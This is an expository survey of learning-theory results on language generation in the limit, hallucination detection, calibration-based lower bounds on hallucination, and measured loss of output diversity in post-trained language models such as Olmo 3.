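In the random version, each draw is a string with its correct label, and every string, valid or not, has positive probability. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can then identify K at an exponential rate for every countable collection. A generator that draws unseen strings from the language the learner identifies achieves full breadth at the same rate. Identification cannot be faster than exponential if two different candidate languages share a string.

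The rule above already achieves this rate because it is correct once finitely many particular strings have appeared. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves the rate for valid generation for the same reason.

In the run above, the rule is wrong until 2 appears, since L₂ and L₃ differ only on 2. Labels on strings such as −50, which are in neither language, do not help separate the two.

Kalavasis and colleagues use a more general method that works for any learner that succeeds in the limit:

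1. Split the sample in half, and divide the first half into batches of some size t.
2. Run a copy of the learner on each batch, and check whether the language it names agrees with every label in the second half.
3. Choose the smallest t for which fewer than a quarter of the copies fail this check, and take a majority vote among copies trained on batches of that size.

With only valid examples, the check would be unreliable because a copy that wrongly named ℤ would always pass. The earlier voting method therefore had to guess the batch size, so its rate was only almost exponential.

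### Detecting hallucinations

A detector tries to recognise hallucinations instead of preventing them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) defines detection as a separate game. The adversary picks K, an enumeration of K, and any fixed set of strings G, which represents everything a language model can output. At each step, the detector receives an example, checks finitely many strings of its choice for membership in G or in particular candidates, and answers whether G contains any string outside K. It succeeds if, for every K, enumeration and G, its answers are correct from some finite step on.

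With valid examples only, a detector exists for a countable collection exactly when a learner can identify the collection.

At step t, a detector built from a learner takes the language the learner names and checks whether any of the first t strings, in a fixed order, belongs to G but not to that language. If one does, the detector answers that G hallucinates. Once the learner has settled on K, any such answer is correct. If G contains a string outside K, the detector eventually checks it.

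One can build a learner from a detector by running a separate copy of the detector on each candidate, with that candidate as G. At step t, the learner outputs the first of L₁, …, L_t that contains all the examples and for which the detector reports no hallucinations. An example eventually rules out any candidate before K that lacks a string of K, and the detector eventually flags any that properly contains K. K itself passes both tests, so the learner settles on it.

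On the threshold family, detection fails even when G = ℤ. The detector must report hallucinations if K is any Lᵢ and none if K is ℤ. The adversary can use the same stages as in the proof of Gold's theorem, ending each one when the detector reports a hallucination. The finished stream enumerates ℤ, so all these reports are wrong.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with a collection whose i-th language contains all multiples of i, and state that no detector exists for it. This is a mistake, because a learner can identify this collection by guessing the multiples of the examples' greatest common divisor. If the examples are 12, 18 and 8, the divisor falls from 12 to 6 to 2. It is correct once the smallest element of K has appeared, so a detector only has to look for a number in G that is not a multiple of the divisor.

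When the stream also contains labelled invalid strings, detection is possible for every collection. The detector reports no hallucination until a string in G is labelled invalid, and reports a hallucination at every step after that. This rule does not use the candidate languages. A report of a hallucination is certain to be correct, but the next label could always overturn a report of none, so the detector can never certify that a model is free of hallucination.

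The definition also counts a single invalid string in G as a hallucination, however improbable. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a weaker task in which the detector only has to determine whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

To support their theorem, they cite experiments in which language models were poor at finding errors in other models' answers and improved when people gave them feedback. But these experiments concern individual answers, while the theorem concerns everything a model can output. In the theory, a detector can easily judge a single answer w from valid examples by calling w a hallucination until it appears among them, which must happen if w is valid. This is correct in the limit but useless in practice, since the detector calls every correct answer a hallucination until someone supplies it as an example. The impossibility arises only when G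 is infinite.

### Asking whether a string is valid

Charikar and Pabbaraju study a generator that can ask once per step whether a string of its choice belongs to K, and always receives the correct answer. In a membership query, the generator instead asks whether a string belongs to the candidate language at a known position on the list.

A generator that can ask unlimited questions can label every string itself by asking about the strings in a fixed order. Bai and colleagues prove that a learner with this power can identify every countable collection, in a number of steps that depends on K but not on the order of the examples. For example, if K is L₃, the answers for 0, 1, −1 and 2 are all "no", and L₃ is then the first candidate that agrees with them, whatever examples the adversary has shown.

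Questions can also reduce the number of examples a generator needs before its output is valid. The earlier collection, which consists of O (the odd positive integers) and all the languages Eₘ, has no uniform bound on this number. If the generator can ask one question, whether 2 is valid, it can be correct from the first step, because 2 belongs to every Eₘ and not to O.

#### The generation-feedback dimension

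Charikar and Pabbaraju show that questions make a uniform bound possible exactly when the generation-feedback dimension is finite. At each step, some candidates fit all the examples and answers so far. The dimension is the largest d such that, whatever strategy the generator follows, the adversary can reach a step where it has shown at least d distinct examples and these candidates have no unseen string in common. If there is no largest d, the dimension is infinite.

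Uniform generation with feedback is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, the generator can choose its questions so that, once d + 1 distinct examples have appeared, there is always a common unseen string for it to output. If the generator asks no questions, the definition reduces to the closure dimension, and the earlier argument that a finite dimension is necessary carries over.

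The regular languages have infinite dimension. The adversary can answer "no" to every question about a string it has not shown, and show only strings that the generator has not asked about. After d steps, the infinite regular languages consistent with its answers and examples share only the d examples. So although questions let a learner eventually identify every regular language, they do not give a generator a waiting time that works for all of them.

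#### Finitely many questions add nothing in the limit

Bai and colleagues prove that if a generator can generate in the limit from a collection by asking at most a fixed number of questions, then so can a generator that asks none. At each step, the second generator reruns the first from the beginning on all the examples so far, and answers each question "yes" if the string has appeared as an example and "no" if it has not.

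Some of these answers are wrong at first. But the first generator would ask only finitely many questions if it received correct answers, and every valid string it would ask about must eventually appear. From then on, every answer in the rerun is correct, so the rerun reproduces the first generator's output.

This argument only requires each run to contain finitely many questions, so it also covers a generator that decides during the run how many to ask. It works whether the output is a set of strings or the name of a language. Finitely many questions therefore cannot make an unidentifiable collection identifiable or allow exact breadth on it.

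A generator can do more with unlimited questions, even if its only goal is valid generation. An earlier example of a union with no generator combined two types of language: sets that contain every negative integer, and sets made of finitely many integers together with every integer from some i upward. With questions, a generator can output unseen negative integers and ask about each one. If K is of the first type, every answer is "yes". A "no" means K is of the second type, so the generator switches to larger and larger positive integers.

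Bai and colleagues extend this method to every countable union of collections that each allow uniform generation. The generator works through the collections in turn and moves on whenever an answer shows that the current collection is wrong. It can never stop asking questions, because the next answer might be the first "no".

### Does this support human feedback?

Developers usually train a chatbot to predict large amounts of text and then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Kalavasis and colleagues infer that such feedback can be crucial for reducing hallucination while limiting mode collapse, because it encodes negative examples. Karbasi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for training hallucination detectors.

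Feedback can indeed supply information that valid text lacks. The theorems, however, rely on labels that are much better than human feedback.

**The rule above needs correct labels.** A single wrong label makes it reject K forever. If only finitely many labels are wrong, a generator can extend the list of candidates as Mehrotra and colleagues do for noisy examples. It then settles on a language that differs from K only on the mislabelled strings, and can achieve approximate breadth by leaving out the first n strings at step n.

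Detection is more sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose the candidates are ℕ and ℕ∖{5}, G is ℕ, and 5 is labeled "invalid". If one label may be wrong, K could be either candidate. G hallucinates only if K is ℕ∖{5}, so no detector can be right in both cases.

For every wrong candidate before K, the generator needs a label on some string where that candidate differs from K. But people mostly judge what a model produces, which may not include such strings. In the threshold family, if the generator always outputs the largest example plus one, every judgement will be "valid" and none will eliminate a candidate, because every remaining candidate contains that number. Feedback on a generator's own outputs helps only if some of them might be invalid. The method of Bai and colleagues asks about the same strings it outputs, so it risks producing invalid ones.

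**The judgements must concern validity.** A person may prefer one answer to another because of its tone or length, and both answers may be true or both false. Such comparisons do not show which strings lie outside K.

If a generator asks only finitely many questions and then sees only valid examples, exact breadth is impossible on every unidentifiable collection. This limit matters in practice because any set of labels that people collect is finite. For example, if the labels confirm that −1 to −1,000,000 are all valid, the language L₋₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ still fits as well as ℤ does.

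A finite amount of feedback may still eliminate many wrong candidates sooner, as the question about 2 does. But the theorems do not show how fast hallucinations fall as labels are added, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection needs. The theorems also do not predict whether post-training makes a real model's answers more or less varied; that has to be measured.

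## Calibration: why covering arbitrary facts forces fabrication

Every result so far treats a language as a set of strings, and most ignore how often a generator produces each one. Kalai and Vempala (2023) study these frequencies in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They prove that a model whose probabilities match those of its training source must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if every training document is true.

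### Calibration for a generator

In their model, a factoid is an arbitrary piece of information that is either true or false, such as the claim that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. The set of factoids is large but finite. Each training document is an independent random draw from the same source and contains at most one factoid, which is always true. After training, the language model produces factoids at random, without a prompt. Its hallucination rate is the probability that a factoid it produces is false.

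A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this to a generator by grouping all factoids that it produces with the same probability. The generator is calibrated if it gives each group the same total probability as the source does.

Suppose the source produces four factoids with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that produces them with probabilities 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 is calibrated, because in both cases the first two add up to 0.7 and the last two to 0.3. A model with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 gives the first two a total of 0.8 instead of 0.7, so its miscalibration is 0.1. Calibration is a weak requirement in some ways, since a model that produces every factoid equally often, true or false, is also calibrated.

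Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that exact calibration implies full coverage, meaning that the model gives positive probability to every fact, because any group that contains a fact has positive probability in the source. A model can have full coverage without being calibrated, since it can produce every fact with the wrong frequencies.

### The lower bound

The theorem assumes that false factoids far outnumber true ones. It also assumes that, given the training data, all factoids that do not appear in the data are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source. This second assumption excludes systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule.

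Let n be the number of training documents, and let M be the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99 percent,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n.

For example, take a million posts about who ate what and where. Suppose half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions, and there are a billion false combinations for every true one. The last two terms total less than one percentage point, so a calibrated model hallucinates at least 49 percent of the time. A model with a miscalibration of 0.05 hallucinates at least 44 percent of the time.

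M is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that one more document would contain a new fact. The reasoning is that if we set aside one training document at random, its fact is missing from the others exactly when that fact appears only once. In the example, true lunches that are not in the training data have about half of the source's probability, so a calibrated model must give about half of its probability to unseen lunches. Almost all unseen lunches are false, and the training data doesn't show which ones are true.

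The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that picks a random training fact with probability 1 − M and a random unseen factoid otherwise. It is almost calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most M.

For facts that usually appear more than once, M is small and the bound is weak. Kalai and Vempala count references to published articles among these facts, because authors advertise their work in many places. They conclude that invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

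### The assumptions side by side

| | Calibration theorem | Generation in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Total probability of false statements | Any false string in the output, however improbable |
| Time | After a given number of documents | From some finite step on |
| Data | Random draws from a typical source | Any order an adversary chooses, or random draws from any distribution on K |
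| Structure of the facts | The data give no clue about unseen facts | K is on a known countable list |
| Number of possible statements | Finite | Infinite |

The hallucination rate and miscalibration depend on probabilities, whereas validity and breadth depend only on which strings a model can produce. A model that produces one false string in every 10³⁰ attempts violates validity if its output is treated as a set, but its hallucination rate is almost zero. A model that copies the source but leaves out infinitely many strings with a total probability of 1 percent lacks even approximate breadth, but its miscalibration is about 0.01.

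If a source contains a million equally likely facts, M is about 37 percent after a million documents but only about 0.005 percent after ten million. For any fixed source, the chance that the next document contains something new tends to zero as the sample grows, and so does the lower bound. A model that reproduces its training documents at their observed frequencies never errs, and its miscalibration also tends to zero. But if K is infinite, this model still misses infinitely many strings at every step, so the theorem on exact breadth applies even as the calibration bound vanishes.

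**Typical versus adversarial data.** Kalai and Vempala draw the source itself at random from a distribution over possible worlds. Their bound holds in all but 1 percent of cases, even for an algorithm whose designer knows that distribution. A theorem about generation in the limit, by contrast, has to hold for every language K and every enumeration of it.

Kalavasis and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of the calibration theorem, which gives a numerical lower bound under assumptions about the training distribution. They ask whether full breadth and validity can coexist at all.

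The calibration theorem doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result that valid generation is always possible, because the theorem applies to unstructured facts, while their result applies to languages drawn from a countable list.

### The birthday collection

In this example, there are infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each string names one person and gives one of 365 days as that person's birthday. Each language contains exactly one such string for every person, and the collection contains a language for every possible assignment of birthdays.

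No generator can produce valid strings from this collection in the limit. The adversary first shows any birthday for person 1, then responds to each of the generator's outputs as follows.

1. If the output is the generator's second guess about a person who has not appeared, the adversary shows that person.
2. Otherwise, it shows the lowest-numbered person who has not appeared.
3. In both cases, it chooses a birthday that the generator has not guessed for that person.

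The generator never makes more than two guesses about a person before that person appears, so there is always an unguessed birthday to assign them. Every guess about an unseen person is therefore false. A guess about someone who has already appeared is either false or a repeat.

The adversary must also eventually show every person. The first rule applies only to people about whom the generator has already made one guess. There are only finitely many such people at any time, and each use of the rule removes one without adding another. The second rule therefore applies infinitely often, and every person appears. The finished stream enumerates a language in the collection, and every output of the generator is wrong.

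If the birthdays were random, a first guess about an unseen person would be false with probability 364/365, but the adversary makes it certain to be false.

This does not contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which applies only to countable collections of languages, because there are uncountably many ways to assign a birthday to each of infinitely many people.

### When only countably many assignments are possible

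Suppose that all but finitely many people were born on 1 January. The exceptions can be any people with any birthdays, but the collection of possible languages is still countable, because each language is described by a finite list of exceptions.

Valid generation is possible again, because a generator can always output the claim that the person after the highest-numbered one shown so far was born on 1 January. If person m is the last exception, every such claim is valid once m different people have appeared.

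There is still no bound that works for every K. Whatever the first million birthdays are, some assignments fit all of them and give the next person a birthday other than 1 January. In the terms used for uniform generation, the closure of every sample is the sample itself.

Even exact breadth is possible on this collection, as it is on any countable family of birthday assignments. No assignment is a proper subset of another, so every language trivially has a tell-tale, and a learner can name the first assignment on the list that fits the examples. The obstacle to exact breadth is nesting among the candidates, which birthday assignments don't have. The calibration theorem depends instead on the fact that seen facts give no information about unseen ones.

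When the candidate languages form a countable list, the facts seen so far must eventually help predict new ones. Suppose that K has a prior probability of one in a billion, and that each new birthday is equally likely to be any of the 365 days, given the earlier ones. By Bayes' rule, each example that fits K multiplies its probability by 365. After four examples the probability would exceed 1, which is impossible, so the birthdays can be this unpredictable for at most three people.

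If K starts with a much smaller probability, the unpredictable stretch can be longer. For a million birthdays to be unpredictable, K's initial probability must be at most 365 to the power of −1,000,000, and a countable list can include such a K. The wait for reliable guesses can therefore be arbitrarily long, though it is always finite. The calibration theorem describes what happens during the wait.

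### Giving up coverage

In both theories, a generator can avoid falsehoods by giving up coverage. In the calibration model, it can do this by repeating only facts from the training data. It then gives unseen factoids a total probability of zero, while the source gives the true ones about M. The hallucination rate is zero, but the loss of coverage, which Kalai and Vempala call miscalibration, is about M, or 50 percent in the lunch example.

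Generation in the limit forbids repeating examples, so the generator has to find new strings that are safe. In the countable birthday collection, it can restrict itself to people with very high numbers and claim that all of them were born on 1 January, but this results in mode collapse.

Miscalibration helps a model avoid hallucination only if the model also stops making new statements. Das and Srivastava use "innovation" to mean any probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about sparse and unpredictable facts, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Most unseen statements are false and nothing in the data favours the true ones, so the model's new statements are probably false whether it spreads its probability over many of them or concentrates on one.

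Suppose there are at most a million facts and a billion unseen statements. Then, with probability at least 90 percent, at least 99 percent of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the training set grows, as long as the number of unseen statements stays the same.

Every output in the generation game must be new, so the generator innovates at every step. It can succeed only because the list of candidate languages eventually lets it infer something about strings it has not seen. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs could play a similar role, letting a model keep innovating while hallucinating less.

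### How the 2025 paper describes the relation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) discusses both lines of work. It summarizes the papers by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues as showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse.

The claim that a generator must either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse holds if the collection is unidentifiable and mode collapse means any failure of exact breadth. It is too strong for weaker notions of coverage, because a generator whose outputs are eventually all valid can still cover half of the target language K, as measured by lower density. It also doesn't apply to countable birthday collections, where a generator can eventually avoid both hallucination and mode collapse.

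The closest connection between the two theories is in their proofs, which both turn a generator into a judge of validity. The learner that Kalavasis and colleagues build treats a string as valid if it is an example or the generator can produce it. Kalai and colleagues use a threshold instead. If there are E possible errors, their judge accepts a string when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They test this judge on a mixture in which half the strings come from the source and half are random errors, and prove that

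model's error rate ≥ 2 · (judge's error rate) − (number of valid strings)/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration only at the threshold. It is the difference between the model's probability of producing a string that the judge accepts and the source's probability of doing so. Standard training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the probabilities of those strings would improve the training score.

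For birthdays, this approach gives a sharper result than the 2023 theorem. There are 364 wrong dates for each correct one, so the term 300 · (true factoids / false factoids) comes to 82 percentage points and leaves almost nothing of the earlier bound. The new version adds prompts and allows the answer "I don't know". With N training examples, it states that, with probability at least 99 percent,

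error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of the examples that give the birthday of a person whose birthday appears only once. If N is a billion and s is 20 percent, a model with δ = 0 must give a wrong birthday at least 18.9 percent of the time.

Kalai and colleagues stress that not every language model has to make such errors. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but their bound implies that its δ must be large. Models that always answer "I don't know" or only recite random training examples also avoid errors, but by their account these models fail at density estimation, the task of reproducing the source distribution.

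## Do the theorems explain hallucination and mode collapse in real language models?

The calibration results concern how often a model errs after a given number of examples. The theorems on generation in the limit have a looser connection to practice, although the researchers who prove them often present them as relevant to chatbots. Kleinberg and Wei call the tension between validity and breadth a central issue in applied work, and they hope that exact definitions of breadth will eventually help people measure how uniform deployed models' output is.

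### The case for applying them

The theorems don't assume a particular architecture, so a proof that no generator can do something applies to every neural network, whatever its size or training method. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* contrasts this approach with studies of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Results about transformers may stop mattering when developers change the design, but Angluin's condition would still limit exact breadth.

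The impossibility of exact breadth also holds when the examples are drawn at random instead of ordered by an adversary. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this first for generators that write one token at a time and later for all generators. They also say that most of their results extend to generation with prompts.

Supporters also point to the resemblance between real models and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, which makes errors early and narrows its output later. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe the algorithm as a loop that goes through possible representations of the language and refines them as examples arrive, which they say almost any method of generating language must do.

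Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the early errors an analogue of hallucination "at a high level", and they ask whether the trade-off is fundamental but don't assert that it is. They don't object to developers' heavy use of statistical patterns in text, but their main claim is that generation is possible even without such patterns.

Kalavasis and colleagues state more strongly that a language model with breadth must hallucinate, though they think feedback could avoid this. Ganju and colleagues similarly conclude that hallucination makes breadth possible and that a generator can minimise hallucination but not eliminate it. That conclusion holds in their setting, where strings have deadlines. Without deadlines, a generator can cover half of K and still stop making errors.

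### A softmax model can produce every string

A language model computes a score zᵢ for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The exponential in the softmax is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every token, including the end-of-text marker, has a positive probability at every position. Every finite string is therefore possible, whether true, false or meaningless. A false sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ but still belongs to the support.

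Under Kalavasis and colleagues' definitions, a softmax model has full breadth and also hallucinates, both before and after training, because its support contains every string, valid or invalid. This fits the conclusion that breadth brings hallucination, but the proof relies on K being hard to identify. A softmax model would fail the validity requirement even if K were the only candidate on the list, so it makes no difference whether the candidates have tell-tales.

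Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, which makes some strings impossible. A system that always keeps 40 tokens can produce about 10¹⁶ different strings of ten tokens, almost certainly including many false ones. It also cannot produce any valid string containing a token that ranked below the top 40 at its position. Such a system therefore usually lacks both validity and breadth. If it also has a maximum output length, it can produce only finitely many strings, so it misses infinitely many strings of any infinite K.

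A defender of the theorems could count only strings above some probability as the model's output, instead of the whole support. A fixed cutoff would again give a finite set, since at most a million strings can each have a probability of one in a million or more. A cutoff that falls as strings get longer can leave an infinite set, and the theorem is then nontrivial. The adversary in the uniqueness argument reacts only to the set, not to how it was obtained from the model, so on an unidentifiable collection no cutoff rule can guarantee a set that ends up equal to the unseen part of K.

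This result limits how well a model and a cutoff together can separate valid strings from invalid ones, not how rarely the model errs. A chatbot that invents a fact once in a million answers can have the same support as one that invents a fact in every third answer. A model with varied prose can likewise have the same support as one that gives the same reply 99 times in 100. Kalai and Vempala's bound, based on facts that appear only once in the training data, is closer to what users complain about because it concerns frequencies.

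### What a worst-case limit leaves out

The impossibility theorems show that every generator fails on some K, but they do not imply that a given generator fails on the K that matters. In the threshold family, the generator that outputs all unseen integers above the smallest example succeeds on every Lᵢ and fails only on ℤ. The theorems do not determine which list of candidates describes a real model's situation, so anyone applying them to English or to the facts of the world would have to specify the list and explain why a model needs to succeed on every candidate in it.

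The theorems describe behavior in the limit, which weakens the positive results more than the negative ones. Eventual validity puts no bound on early errors, so it guarantees nothing about a model that stops training at a particular point. The negative results show that no amount of valid data is enough, but they don't show how large the failure is. In the one-gap family, for example, a generator can fail infinitely often while omitting only one number each time.

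Unlike the generators in the theorems, a real network also has a fixed number of parameters, each stored with finite precision. It can therefore behave in only finitely many ways, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may need to consider new candidates forever. Standard training adjusts the parameters to predict the next token rather than working through a list of candidate languages. This objective rewards matching the frequencies in the data, and nothing in it makes a model restrict its output to a smaller language to avoid invalid strings.

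Kleinberg and Mullainathan's extension to prompts shows a difficulty that the basic game leaves out. Suppose there are two candidate languages. Both contain every string that starts with a. One also contains the odd-length strings that start with b, and the other contains the even-length ones. Without prompts, a generator can output strings that start with a and never make an error. With prompts, the adversary can show any number of strings that start with a and then ask for a continuation of b. Whichever length the generator picks, the answer is wrong for one candidate. No fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a correct answer, even with only two languages. A chatbot asked about an obscure subject is in a similar position, because it can't choose a topic on which it is reliable.

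A chatbot can also decline to answer. If K counts "I don't know" as a valid reply to every question, a generator that always gives this reply never errs, so validity under prompts becomes trivial. If K excludes it, the reply counts as an error even when it is honest. K is also fixed, while facts change. A sentence naming the current prime minister can be true when the training data is collected and false a year later. Putting a date in every sentence would keep K fixed, but the model would then need to get facts right for dates that no example covers.

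Researchers accept that the model is abstract. Mehrotra and colleagues write that more realistic theoretical models can yield sharper insights, and their work on contaminated streams is one attempt at such a model. Kleinberg and colleagues study bounded memory and note that another group has independently studied generators with limited storage space. These extensions make the data and the generator more realistic, but they mostly still define an error as a string outside a fixed set.

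### How many examples the guarantee can cost

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that generation doesn't fundamentally need statistical regularities. This is true in the limit, but the number of examples required can be enormous. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, calculated this number for several standard kinds of language. They considered uniform generation from finite collections, where the number of examples needed always has a bound, which depends on the largest finite set of strings that some group of candidate languages has in common.

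Their simplest example has two languages over an alphabet of n symbols, numbered 1 to n. In one, each odd-numbered symbol appears at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. In the other, the roles are reversed. A string in both languages contains every symbol exactly once, so there are n! common strings. For 20 symbols, this is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a generator needs more examples than that before it can be sure of a valid output. The length of each language's description, however, grows only in proportion to n.

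For the regular languages, the number can grow doubly exponentially with the number of candidates. One of the constructions divides strings into two-letter blocks over the letters 0 and 1 and restricts only the blocks in odd positions. With a limit of ten, the four candidates work as follows:

- The first allows at most ten blocks 00.
- The second allows at most ten blocks 01 between one block 00 and the next.
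- The third allows at most ten blocks 10 between blocks that come earlier in the order 00, 01, 10, 11.
- The fourth does the same for blocks 11.

A string that belongs to all four candidates can contain 10 blocks of 00, 110 blocks of 01, 1,210 blocks of 10 and 13,310 blocks of 11 in the odd positions, with anything in the even positions. The candidates therefore share finitely many strings, but more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, a number with over 3,000 digits.

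For context-free languages, no algorithm can calculate how many examples are enough for a given pair of grammars. Arenas and colleagues prove this by turning any computer program into two grammars. The strings that both grammars allow are records of the program's complete run, with one of two separators after each step. If the program halts after t steps, there are 2ᵗ such records. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient number of examples would give an upper limit on t, which would solve the halting problem.

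These problems can arise even when the languages are identifiable. Angluin proved that pattern languages are identifiable, but Arenas and colleagues give pairs of them that share 2ⁿ strings, although the longer pattern has only 44n symbols.

These figures are numbers of examples, not running times, and they assume that the adversary shows only strings the candidates share. Ordinary data would often identify K much sooner. In the 20-symbol example, a single string that repeats a symbol is enough. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be practical because the languages that models encounter have only small finite overlaps. If so, the success of real models depends on the structure or statistics of language, and the theorem that generation is always possible does not explain it.

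### Measurements before and after post-training

In post-training, developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked accuracy and variety through this stage in 13 versions of the open model family Olmo 3, each with seven billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure variety as the average distance in meaning between the answers.

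The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Instruct started from an early version of Think and then learned from a broader mixture of examples. Both then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

| Version | Variety kept, average of 15 tasks | Correct on a single attempt at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems |
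|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 56% |
| RL-Zero | 93% | 50–61% |
| Think | 38% | 93% |
| Instruct | 34% | 80% |

The finished assistants made fewer errors than the base model and gave less varied answers, which is the direction the theory suggests. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues compared variety among all answers with variety among correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On the maths tasks, 57 to 64 percent remained, and on the programming test HumanEval, less than 10 percent.

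Other models show similar narrowing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The tuned versions produced much less varied stories at sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger tuned models' stories were generally less varied than the smaller ones'.

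The timing of the narrowing does not fit the theory's account. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm narrows as valid examples accumulate, but the Olmo base model was trained on about six trillion tokens and was more varied than the finished assistants. Most of the narrowing came in later training, from far less data. In theory, invalid examples make full breadth possible, and feedback would be a natural way to supply them. Yet the training stages that include feedback left these models far less varied than the base model.

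### Measuring breadth without knowing K

The theory measures coverage as a share of the target language K, but nobody has a list of all good stories or metaphors. Researchers therefore measure how similar a model's answers are to one another, which leaves room for dispute. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and also resemble each other. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and described the answers as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

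Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river and 13.6 percent to a weaver. Another 35 comparisons appeared, most of them rarely. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics. The original study counted two answers as convergent if their similarity exceeded 0.8, but 20 to 32 percent of pairs that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study has a matched set of human answers.

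A strong preference for rivers does not count as mode collapse in the theory, since the rarer comparisons are still possible.

### Other explanations of narrowing

In the theory, a generator gives up breadth because it cannot determine which strings are valid. Several mechanisms would narrow a real model's output even if it could identify every string in K.

Think lost 62 percent of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data, because Think's two teachers gave similar answers. Retraining Instruct on broader examples recovered a median of 40 percent of the variety that Think had lost at that stage.

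Reward optimization is another. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises a reward r while penalising distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose there are ten valid stories, each equally likely at first, and one has a reward 1 point higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, that story becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as any other and has 99.96 percent of the probability. Every story is valid, so uncertainty about K does not cause this concentration. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, aims for the distribution given by the same formula. It reduced Instruct's variety by a further 23 percentage points but Think's by only 4, probably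 because Think had little variety left. The type of reward also affects variety. RL-Zero models trained on code that either passes or fails its tests kept 88 percent of the base model's variety, while those trained to follow instructions kept 99 percent.

Decoding, the method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities, also affects variety. Its main setting is temperature, which flattens the probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared an instruction-tuned Llama model of eight billion parameters with a version trained for diversity. The ordinary model was less varied at a temperature of 1.2 than the diversity-trained version was at 0.8, so temperature alone could not make up the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that models can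 still produce some of the missing answers.

### Whether errors and variety move against each other

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that raising the temperature increases creativity but reduces factual reliability. Measurements support this mainly at high temperatures. When *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 in models trained by several methods, their answers became more varied and no less factual. *p-less Sampling* (2025) tested Llama 2, an older model, on a set of science questions and found a tradeoff only at temperatures above 1, where variety rose and accuracy fell.

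Accuracy and variety can also change separately when other parts of the system change. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, accuracy fell by 18 percent on GSM8K and 32 percent on HumanEval, but variety did not recover. Think is also more accurate than Instruct on GSM8K and slightly more varied on average. Less variety can make errors more consistent. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than a single attempt, because the models had converged on the misconception.

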